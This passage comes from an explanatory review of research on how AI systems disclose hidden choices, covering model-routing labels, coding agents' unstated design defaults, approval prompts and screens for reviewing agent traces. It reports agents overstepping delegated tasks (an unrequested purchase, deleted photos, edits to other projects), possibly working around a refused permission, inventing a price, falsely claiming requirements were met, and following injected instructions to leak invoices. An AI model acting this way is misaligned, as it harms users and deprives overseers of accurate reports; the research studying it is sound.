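Both views are partly right. Most users gain little from learning that GPT-6 Sol wrote a recipe, and the name alone would not tell them whether to trust the recipe. They might notice the name but not understand it, and understanding is one of the four steps a disclosure must get through. A label such as "Quick answer, without extra thinking" would tell them more, especially beside a button for trying again with more thinking. A prominent notice is most justified when ChatGPT departs from what the user selected, because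 the menu is then misleading. A small label is enough when the user has left the choice to the system.

There is little evidence of how often people notice a switch. Many people complained about the launch in August 2025, but OpenAI had removed the old models, cut allowances and introduced a faulty router all at once. Falcon thought people were upset mainly because GPT-5 did not feel like a big advance. The 25 days of reduced thinking might have been a better test, but OpenAI did not say in its notes whether it found the mistake through users' complaints or its own checks. The Decoder's report on the "Regenerate" label does not include how many people used it.

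The same problem affects OpenAI's training of the router. OpenAI trained it partly on when users switched models, and people are less likely to switch if they don't know that a weaker model has answered. Without disclosure, the training data therefore lacks some of the corrections the router needs. Training on which answers people prefer may not make up for this, because users can prefer a quick, fluent answer that is wrong.

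OpenAI could test whether a label helps by showing it to a random half of users and counting how often each half asked for another answer, separately for right and wrong answers. It has already run a similar test on real conversations, comparing GPT-5's fast model with GPT-4o for sycophancy. The label would be useful if people mostly retried wrong answers, but little better than the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment if it increased retries equally for right and wrong ones.

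## Design decisions and permissions in AI coding agents

A ChatGPT answer can carry a label naming the one model that wrote it, but a coding agent makes dozens of choices in response to a single request. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex read a program's files, edit them and run commands until they finish a task. A programmer usually describes the result she wants in a sentence or two, and the agent decides whatever she left open.

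### What one request leaves open

Suppose a conference organiser runs a small web application for submitted papers. Anyone with an account can open any paper's page, which shows the PDF, status, authors, reviewers and reviews. She tells a coding agent, "Restrict who can see this page." Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a fuller version of this task in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, but it still left much undecided.

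The application has four kinds of user: administrators, authors, reviewers and everyone else. The page contains five kinds of information, so there are 20 combinations of user and information. If the agent can either allow or forbid access for each combination, more than a million policies (2²⁰) are possible. Most would be absurd, but several would be sensible, and the person who made the request did not specify which one to use.

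| Decision the organiser never stated | One reasonable answer | Another reasonable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do reviewers see who wrote the paper? | Yes | No, so that reviewing is blind on both sides |
| When do authors see their reviews? | As soon as a reviewer submits one | After the conference decides on the paper |
| What does an author who also reviews other papers see? | Everything either role allows | Only what her role for this paper allows |
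| Does the rule cover the PDF's own web address? | Yes | No, only the page that links to it |
| What happens to visitors who have not signed in? | They get a login page | They get an error message |

Some of these choices are visible in the code. A programmer who reads the lines the agent changed can see that the page no longer shows authors' names to reviewers. A check that the agent did not write is harder to notice. One participant in Kasibatla's study reported that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could still open the PDF because the code had no check on its address. If an agent never touches that part of the program, the changed lines will not include it.

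Other choices leave no trace in the code, so even a careful review of it would not reveal them. To test its work, the agent might open a database of real users, read a file of passwords or send text to an outside service. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished program.

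Before taking such actions, agents often show an approval prompt and wait for the user to allow or refuse. But a prompt to approve an edit to the page's file does not show that the edit will leave authors' names visible to reviewers. The same agent can therefore be at level 5 of the disclosure scale for its actions and at level 9 for its design decisions.

### The same defaults from four agents

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a task allows two equally workable designs. They had four agents, two running Claude models and two running OpenAI models, add a feature to a small task-management program. The task involved six such choices, which they studied separately, and their hidden tests accepted either design. In the first stage, they removed all existing code that an agent could have copied.

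| Choice | What the agents did by default | The alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format of a task's identifier | A number: 1 | Text: "1" |
| Style of field names | project_id | projectId |
| Shape of the response | The data alone | The data inside a wrapper |
| Name of a yes-or-no field | completed | is_completed |
| Handling of a missing task | In the feature's own code | In a central error handler |
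| Conversion of priorities to labels | A lookup table | A chain of if-statements |

Each agent made each choice 15 times, and the agents took the default in 359 of the 360 trials, with the one exception coming from one of the Claude models. AI analysts working on the same dataset often reached opposite conclusions, so a user could discover their silent choices by running the analysis twice. Repeating a run would rarely expose the coding agents' choices, because if one run in 360 departs from the default, two runs will differ only about 0.6% of the time. A user who asks a rival company's agent for a second opinion would probably get the same design and might take the agreement as confirmation.

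Testing the program would not help either, since both versions pass and a test can only check a decision that somebody thought to test. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that developers sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

Most users lose little by never seeing these alternatives. The defaults are the most direct way to write each feature in Python, and few people would want a message about whether a field is called "completed" or "is_completed". The identifier's type could matter more, because another program that expects text may fail when it gets a number. Since the agent's usual choices are uniform, a toolmaker could publish them once instead of repeating them in every session.

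In the next stage, Zhu and colleagues restored the existing code, rewritten to use the opposite design throughout. The agents followed the existing code instead of their defaults in 359 of 360 trials. This partly measures obedience, because the agents were instructed to follow the program's conventions. But the instructions did not name the convention, so the agents had to find it in the files.

Whether the agents adopted the alternative convention depended heavily on which files already used it. When the three task files used it and the three project files did not, the agents adopted it in 347 of 360 trials. When the arrangement was reversed, they adopted it in only 13. With one of the OpenAI models, moving two examples of text identifiers to different task files raised adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15. A user who changes a few files to set an example may therefore get either result,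 depending on which files she changes.

An agent that follows existing code can turn an old accident into a rule for a user who never sees the alternative. Existing code shows what earlier developers did, but rarely why. The organiser may have inherited an application whose pages all leave PDFs unprotected because a volunteer was in a hurry. The agent might follow that precedent and leave the next page's PDFs unprotected too, although Zhu and colleagues did not test access controls. If the organiser protected the project pages, she still could not assume that the agent would protect the task pages.

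Agents sometimes mention the conflict in their working notes. In 45 runs, one of the Claude models had both the task files and project files with a different identifier format in its context. In 22 of those transcripts, the agent discussed the difference before following the task files. A user who doesn't read the transcript has to rely on the agent's final summary to report the choice truthfully. Researchers test the truthfulness of these summaries separately.

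Written instructions were very effective. Without guidance, when all the existing code favoured the opposite design, the agents tested never used the design the experimenters wanted. They used it in 38 of 60 trials after seeing an example, and in 59 of 60 after reading a rule that the new design took precedence. In four real open-source projects, adding a rule to the file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start raised success from 0 to 117 of 120. The organiser could write such a rule about PDFs if she thought of it, but she relies on the agent to ask about any choice she doesn't anticipate.

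### How often agents ask

Coding agents seldom ask users for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the work that follows it. The average session contained about 13 user messages, so that rate implies about one question every two or three sessions.

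Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or 50% if interruptions count too. These figures don't measure how often the agent guessed wrong about unstated decisions, because they include complaints about ordinary bugs and omit bad choices that users didn't notice. Pushback was about as common when the agent wrote nearly all the code, so people who delegate the programming still object to what they can see.

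A rate of 3% is not necessarily too low. Many turns need no question, such as requests to explain existing code (18% of prompts) or to help save and share versions of it (13%). The participants were also early adopters working on public projects, who may write clearer requests than beginners. Baumann and colleagues say that Anthropic had reported a much higher rate of agents stopping to ask, but they do not explain the difference.

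An agent's questions also interrupt developers. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) cite research in which developers interrupted while fixing a bug needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted while working on architecture or security needed 30 to 60 minutes. They argue that an agent should speak up only when the expected benefit outweighs this disruption. They found no evidence in the public documentation of five coding agents that any of them makes this comparison.

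The comparison resembles the checking rule, seen from the agent's side. A question is worth asking if

q × R > I

where q is the chance that the agent would guess wrong, R the time it would take to put the mistake right, and I the time the interruption costs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the organiser wants authors' names hidden from reviewers, and that changing this later would take two hours. The expected saving is 36 minutes, which justifies a 15-minute interruption. If there is a 5% chance that she dislikes a field name and renaming it takes 20 minutes, the saving is one minute, and the agent should pick a name and get on with it.

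Whether the agent should ask a question depends partly on timing. Just after typing the request, the organiser is still thinking about the page, so a question disrupts her much less than it would an hour later. Asking several questions at the start also interrupts her only once. Rework time is a poor measure of some mistakes, though, because changing the program can't undo their effects. If reviewers have seen who wrote a paper, they will still know after the program is fixed.

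In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 coding agent users, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. Approval prompts mainly cover commands and files, so they give developers little warning of the problems that most often make them intervene.

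### How closely developers read approval prompts

Developers who carefully check an agent's code do not necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

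The 61% sounds worse than the figures for individual types of action. The share of developers who often approved a type without close review ranged from 21% for reading secret or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. If different people had done this for each type, more than 80% would have done it for at least one. The actual figure for the whole sample was 64%, so much of the unexamined approval probably comes from the same people. Some of it may also be sensible, for instance where the agent works in an isolated copy of the system and cannot do much harm.

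Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also be more comfortable with agents in ways the adjustment missed, so the gap does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

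Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands and access to private data, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changed lines give people something concrete to check. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, although a log would record actions that don't change the code.

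The same developers paid much more attention to which AI model they used. Only 27% usually kept the tool's default, and 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. By contrast, before GPT-5, few free ChatGPT users switched to a reasoning model. This comparison is limited because the groups are very different and the developers reported their own habits. But coding tools show the model in a menu, developers know what the names mean, and the choice affects their costs, all of which make people more likely to override a default.

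For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70% said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions, so the replies are only a rough guide to what people do.

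One interviewee complained that close reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This is the same alert fatigue that leads doctors to dismiss drug warnings. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. The rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, just as the rate of overridden drug alerts doesn't show that doctors are.

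An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, is more informative. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Some participants approved each action themselves, some had an automated reviewer and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less of the overreach than either of the other methods, and people approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Participants who could write rules set most of them to "ask", which returned the decision to a person who would probably approve the action.

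Refusing a request can also leave the user uncertain. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had permission to edit every file it touched, but it went beyond its task.

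### Automatic approval by experienced users

Many users eventually turn approval prompts off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that automatic approval becomes more common with experience. Interruptions also become more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

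Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, turning off the prompts improves monitoring, because a person who no longer has to approve dozens of harmless commands can watch where the work is heading. In Wu's survey, developers intervened most often because of the direction of the work.

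The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. The intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns per hundred, while users handed over far more control.

The rise in interruptions could also occur without better monitoring. A beginner can stop an unwanted action by refusing permission, which may not count as an interruption. Suppose she interrupts 5% of turns and refuses permission in another 4%. If she later turns off the permission prompts and interrupts 9% of turns, she intervenes as often as before. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for something to go wrong within a turn. People who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions may always have differed from those who gave it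 up.

Other data give some support to the charge of complacency. In Wu's survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards to compensate. In Baumann's sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns on average. That is closer to Anthropic's figure for beginners, even though the sample consisted of early adopters, but Baumann and Anthropic may define an interruption differently.

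These studies can't show whether the users were complacent, because none of them measured how many problems there were to catch. To find out, researchers would need to plant errors in the agent's work and compare how many each group found. The interruption data do show that many experienced users are still watching.

Watching and interrupting is probably the better method for mistakes that show on the screen and that the user can undo. It works poorly for actions such as reading a password file or deleting data, because the interruption comes after the damage. It also does little for unstated design decisions, because nothing on the screen looks wrong when an agent builds a reasonable page on an assumption the organiser would have rejected.

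### Aporia

Aporia is an experimental tool that asks the programmer about such assumptions before the agent writes any code. Kasibatla and colleagues built it as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, using three copies of Claude Code with different jobs. Others have tried lists of assumptions for agents that work on the web.

Say the organiser enters her request to restrict the page. The first agent reads her program and produces yes-or-no questions, five at a time, such as whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. If she clicks on that question, she sees an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. She answers yes and adds a comment that reviewers should not learn the authors' names either. Her answer then appears in the Decision Bank, a list she can reread and edit at any time.

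She can also add decisions that Aporia did not ask about, for example that administrators may always see everything. For each decision, the second agent writes tests of how the finished program should behave. When she is satisfied with the list, she tells Aporia to go ahead, and the third agent changes the program and runs the tests.

A conventional agent may write a plan in advance stating that authors will not see who reviewed them. The organiser could agree with that sentence without noticing that reviewers will still see the authors' names. A question makes her consider what she wants, much as writing notes about each apartment upgrade did for participants in Steffel's experiment.

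Fourteen programmers, eight of them students, each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 on another with ordinary Claude Code. One task was to control access to the paper page, and the other was to produce a ranked list of suitable reviewers. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, the participants described the rules the program enforced without looking at it, and the researchers compared their descriptions with the code.

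| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules the participant described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Share of described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the participant did not mention | 1.7 | 2.6 |

With Aporia, participants made about three times as many design decisions, and 13.5 times as many in answer to a question. They also held fewer mistaken beliefs about their own programs, averaging about 0.5 each instead of 1.25. After adjusting for the task and the order of the tools, Kasibatla and colleagues estimate that Aporia made such mistakes 79% less likely, though with so few participants the true reduction could plausibly be between 45% and 92%.

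The last row of the table is the closest to a count of silent choices, because it covers rules that were in the program but missing from the participant's account. For example, one participant did not mention that the program listed reviewers alphabetically. Participants left out fewer such rules with Aporia, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Aporia corrects people's beliefs about decisions they know about than that it reveals decisions they are unaware of.

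Participants' own accounts are more encouraging on that point. Nine of the 14 said the questions raised things they had not thought of, and one estimated that she would have missed at least five of her decisions without them. With Claude Code, seven expressed doubts about their design only when they had to describe it in the survey after they had finished, so the survey was itself a kind of disclosure.

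The experiment can't show which part of Aporia helped. The questions may have made people think, or the Decision Bank may have helped them remember their decisions, which was useful because they answered the survey from memory. Eleven participants said they did not always engage with the tests, so the tests probably contributed less to their understanding. Participants rated the Decision Bank much more highly, and several liked that they could take it in at a glance.

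Answering the questions did not seem to be a burden. Reported mental demand and effort were about the same with both tools, whereas in Buçinca's nutrition experiment people disliked the designs that made them think first. But yes-or-no questions are also easy to answer without much thought, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Precedent can evidently sway programmers as well as agents. Another participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because Aporia showed that the existing code already had one.

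Kasibatla and colleagues chose tasks with many open decisions and do not claim that the method suits small, well-defined jobs such as fixing a bug. Many participants said they would use it when they were unsure what they wanted or when the work was critical, and would use a conventional agent for quick edits. This division seems sensible, but users must recognise in advance which requests involve important decisions, and some of those requests, such as "Restrict who can see this page", look like quick edits.

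An agent still chooses which questions to ask, and a programmer who has answered 20 of them may assume that nothing important is left. One participant was confident in the result because Aporia had asked so many questions. Follow-up questions could cover some of what the agent missed. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that once a user has restricted a page, the tool could ask whether the same rule should apply to other addresses that expose the same data. For the organiser, those would include the address of the PDF.

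## Screens for reviewing what an AI agent assumed and did

Aporia asks its questions before the agent starts, but some choices only come up during the work. An agent comparing ticket prices may discover halfway through that an aquarium charges local residents less, when nobody has told it where the family lives. If the agent doesn't stop to ask, the user can learn about the choice only from the record the agent leaves or from a prompt just before it acts.

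### Incidents that people could not see or had not asked for

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents in which an agent failed the people who used or encountered it. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched these for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then checked each candidate against its press reports and removed those that involved no deployed agent or no actual failure.

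The incidents fell into 12 overlapping categories. Wang and colleagues call one of these limited visibility, meaning that people could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do. It occurred in 38 incidents. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated, which Wang and colleagues call a boundary violation. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

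The databases contain only reported incidents, which skews them towards severe harm, consumer products and English-language news. The counts therefore do not show that overstepping is seven times as common as poor visibility. Failures that nobody noticed rarely appear, so silent choices are probably the worst-recorded kind. For example, a traveller who never learns that a refundable rate existed has nothing to report. Boundary violation is also a broad category, which includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the counts cannot be turned into rates.

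The search also missed some incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected and found 23 that qualified, which suggests that they missed roughly 230. All 23 fitted the existing categories of agent failure, so the list of categories is more reliable than the number of incidents in each.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

Many agents show a trace of their steps, reasons and results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people can use a trace to find mistakes. It reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience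 with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result | A mistake that occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three items, but the basket held two |
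| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll to the appetiser section |
| Calculate a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price it could not find |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had read the trace and believed it. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent made up a youth price. Three participants noticed, but even they did not reach the right answer.

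These error counts leave out many silent choices, because the researchers accepted the agent's default unless a participant had asked for something else. For example, the aquarium's prices varied by day. Three participants noticed, and one wanted a calculation based on the average price, another on the highest and the third on weekends only. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

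That assumption seems to have come from the layout of the website. At the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, the agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, it consistently treated the user as a resident. In both cases it took the easier path, regardless of the user's actual address.

Nine of the 12 participants found the agent's trace too long, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Eight wanted to do other work while the agent ran, so they would come back to a long record of actions they had not watched. Some noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. For example, one saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

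### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. A specification had a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and a list of assumptions, which were decisions that affected the answer but that the user had not specified. For the hotel booking, the requirements would include the dates and the number of guests, and one assumption might be that a lower price matters more than free cancellation.

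Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could always open the full trace.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correctly when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

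The first row represents 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each format also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. Participants liked the specification best on average, although one called it "really more confusing". People using it opened the original trace more often than those with the other summaries, because they wanted to know how the agent had reached the result. This may explain the extra time and some of the extra accuracy.

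### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process looked sensible. One of them wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible. To work out the saving on aquarium passes, an agent should open the website, find the prices, multiply them by the number of visits and compare the totals. That plan looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or invented it, so a flowchart, which displays the plan prominently, can easily hide an invented price.

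A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Among all the answers with a reasonable-looking process, the share that are right is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.53

Seeing such a process should raise a user's confidence only from 50% to 53%. These figures are invented, but the increase should be small whenever most mistakes happen within steps rather than in the choice of steps.

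Looking at the agent's process does help when the plan itself is faulty. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had no step for checking whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. Users would miss such errors if the screen left out the process, and several participants felt lost without it.

Evidence on the screen can mislead users in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because it came with "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". The error may involve a criterion the user has not thought of or a source the agent never opened. People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked things like arithmetic, but people often missed errors elsewhere in the work.

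Programmers have the same trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no visible sign. They often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. In terms of the checking rule, they spent effort on checks that had little chance of finding the error.

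### A screen that lists requirements and assumptions

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or assumption to go to highlighted passages and screenshots in the trace.

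Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the ordinary trace and four with the new screen. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | New screen | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
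| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in terms of how much individual results vary. To calculate it, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, then reduce the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. When people caught an error, they took 41.2 seconds less with the new screen, and individual times had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds. The correction for this sample is about 0.97, so

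g = −41.2 / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65

The minus sign means the new screen was faster. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

With only 12 participants, the estimates are imprecise. The interval for time runs from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower, so the new screen probably saved time but may not have. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't show that the screen makes no difference to accuracy. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and with this many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. The intervals for time and confidence also treat the judgements as independent, although each participant made several, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

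Accuracy rose slightly with the new screen because participants rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new screen. They rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new screen.

Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. With the ordinary trace, participants' confidence averaged 5.1 out of 7 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new screen, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each average for wrong answers is based on only 11 missed errors, but if the pattern is real, feeling unsure was no longer a useful warning to look again.

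The green ticks may be partly responsible, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met it, even if the report was false. A tick meant only that the agent had reported meeting the requirement, but a user could easily think that somebody had checked. A real product that built its checklist from the agent's own account would have the same weakness.

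The list of assumptions got a less demanding test than the checklist. All the tasks came from a benchmark with one accepted answer per task, so participants judged whether an answer was correct rather than whether the agent's choices suited them. In one task involving a dog's breed, the new screen showed that the agent had picked the most common breed. A participant said that finding this in the ordinary trace would have taken a lot of reading. Six of the 12 participants thought seeing the assumptions would be more useful in daily life than in the study. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for their own purposes. Disclosing silent choices is supposed to help users notice choices they would change, but the accuracy score did not measure this.

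Participants also wanted to be able to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, and to know what it had looked for but not found. One pointed out that she could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. A line such as "Youth price not found; used an estimate" would have disclosed the most common mistake in the aquarium task.

### The same facts in two arrangements

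Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes is too late for some choices, such as deleting family photos. An approval prompt comes before the action, but the action may look harmless unless the user knows what led up to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

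Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. One screen showed a short description of the action, and another added its exact details. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order.

The fourth screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around what approving would do. It quoted the user's instructions, showed the exact file and recipient, and highlighted the relevant earlier steps. A note just above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The screen did not indicate whether this broke the user's rule.

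| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Replacing the short description with the log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and reorganising the log into a ledger cut them by another 8.3. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that reorganising cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. If the uncertainty is roughly normally distributed, there is about a nine in ten chance that the ledger is better than the log. That would justify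 a larger experiment, but it doesn't prove that the ledger is better.

People with the ledger refused ten more unsafe requests than people with the log but only two more legitimate ones, so they weren't simply refusing everything. They also decided about five seconds faster and answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly (82% versus 77%), though this last difference is uncertain too.

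Unlike the checklist in the Magentic-UI study, the ledger did not seem to create false confidence. People's stated confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, possibly because the ledger stated an effect and left the judgement to the user, whereas a green tick is already a judgement. The ledger also took its facts from a separate recorder rather than from the agent's own account. But its statements were accurate, and Hossain and colleagues say a further study should test whether people catch wrong ones.

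The ledger had no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files before reaching the one in the request.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than most users would meet. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, a user who saw the ledger instead of the short description would spend about 28 more minutes reading per 100 requests. She would also refuse about six more legitimate requests and approve 0.31 fewer unsafe ones. For each unsafe action prevented, she would spend about an hour and a half more reading and mistakenly refuse about 19 more requests. That may be worthwhile for keeping a company's invoices confidential, but not for ordinary edits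 to a file. With so few unsafe requests, people would probably also read less carefully, as developers do with approval prompts.

### Recording decisions to do nothing

A log of actions leaves out anything an agent considered doing but decided against. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) presents SpotMe, an assistant that records some of these decisions. SpotMe runs in a web browser and follows the user's screen, speech and mouse. Every 15 seconds it decides whether to offer help, ask if the user wants help, or stay silent.

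SpotMe's audit panel has an entry for each time it stepped in and for selected times when it stayed silent. Each entry lists what SpotMe saw and heard, how it interpreted the situation, and why it acted or held back. For example, if a user reads a figure aloud as 70% when the chart shows 35%, the entry records the conflict and notes that staying silent would have left the mistake in place. Logging four decisions a minute would add 240 entries an hour, so SpotMe leaves out repeated decisions about an unchanged situation.

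Sixteen people tried SpotMe while exploring public data on fatal police use of force. Before they looked at the panel, some thought SpotMe was slow to respond or waiting for a question. Afterwards they understood that it had been deciding not to interrupt. All 16 agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand the system, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7. One participant disagreed with a decision after reading its entry and wanted to tell SpotMe, "Don't stay silent next time."

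The study does not show whether people would open such a panel unprompted. The panel was available from the start, but the moderators introduced it to everyone in the second stage and had them review its entries. In everyday use, the panel would be at level 8 of the disclosure scale, and people who assume that silence means nothing happened have little reason to open it.

A record of silent decisions could still help someone investigate a problem. The conference organiser, for example, would benefit from an entry showing that her coding agent had considered asking about the PDF's address and decided not to. However, five participants who could see what SpotMe had observed in its panel still wondered how it had concluded, for instance, that they were confused.

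### Everything, all the assumptions, or only what matters

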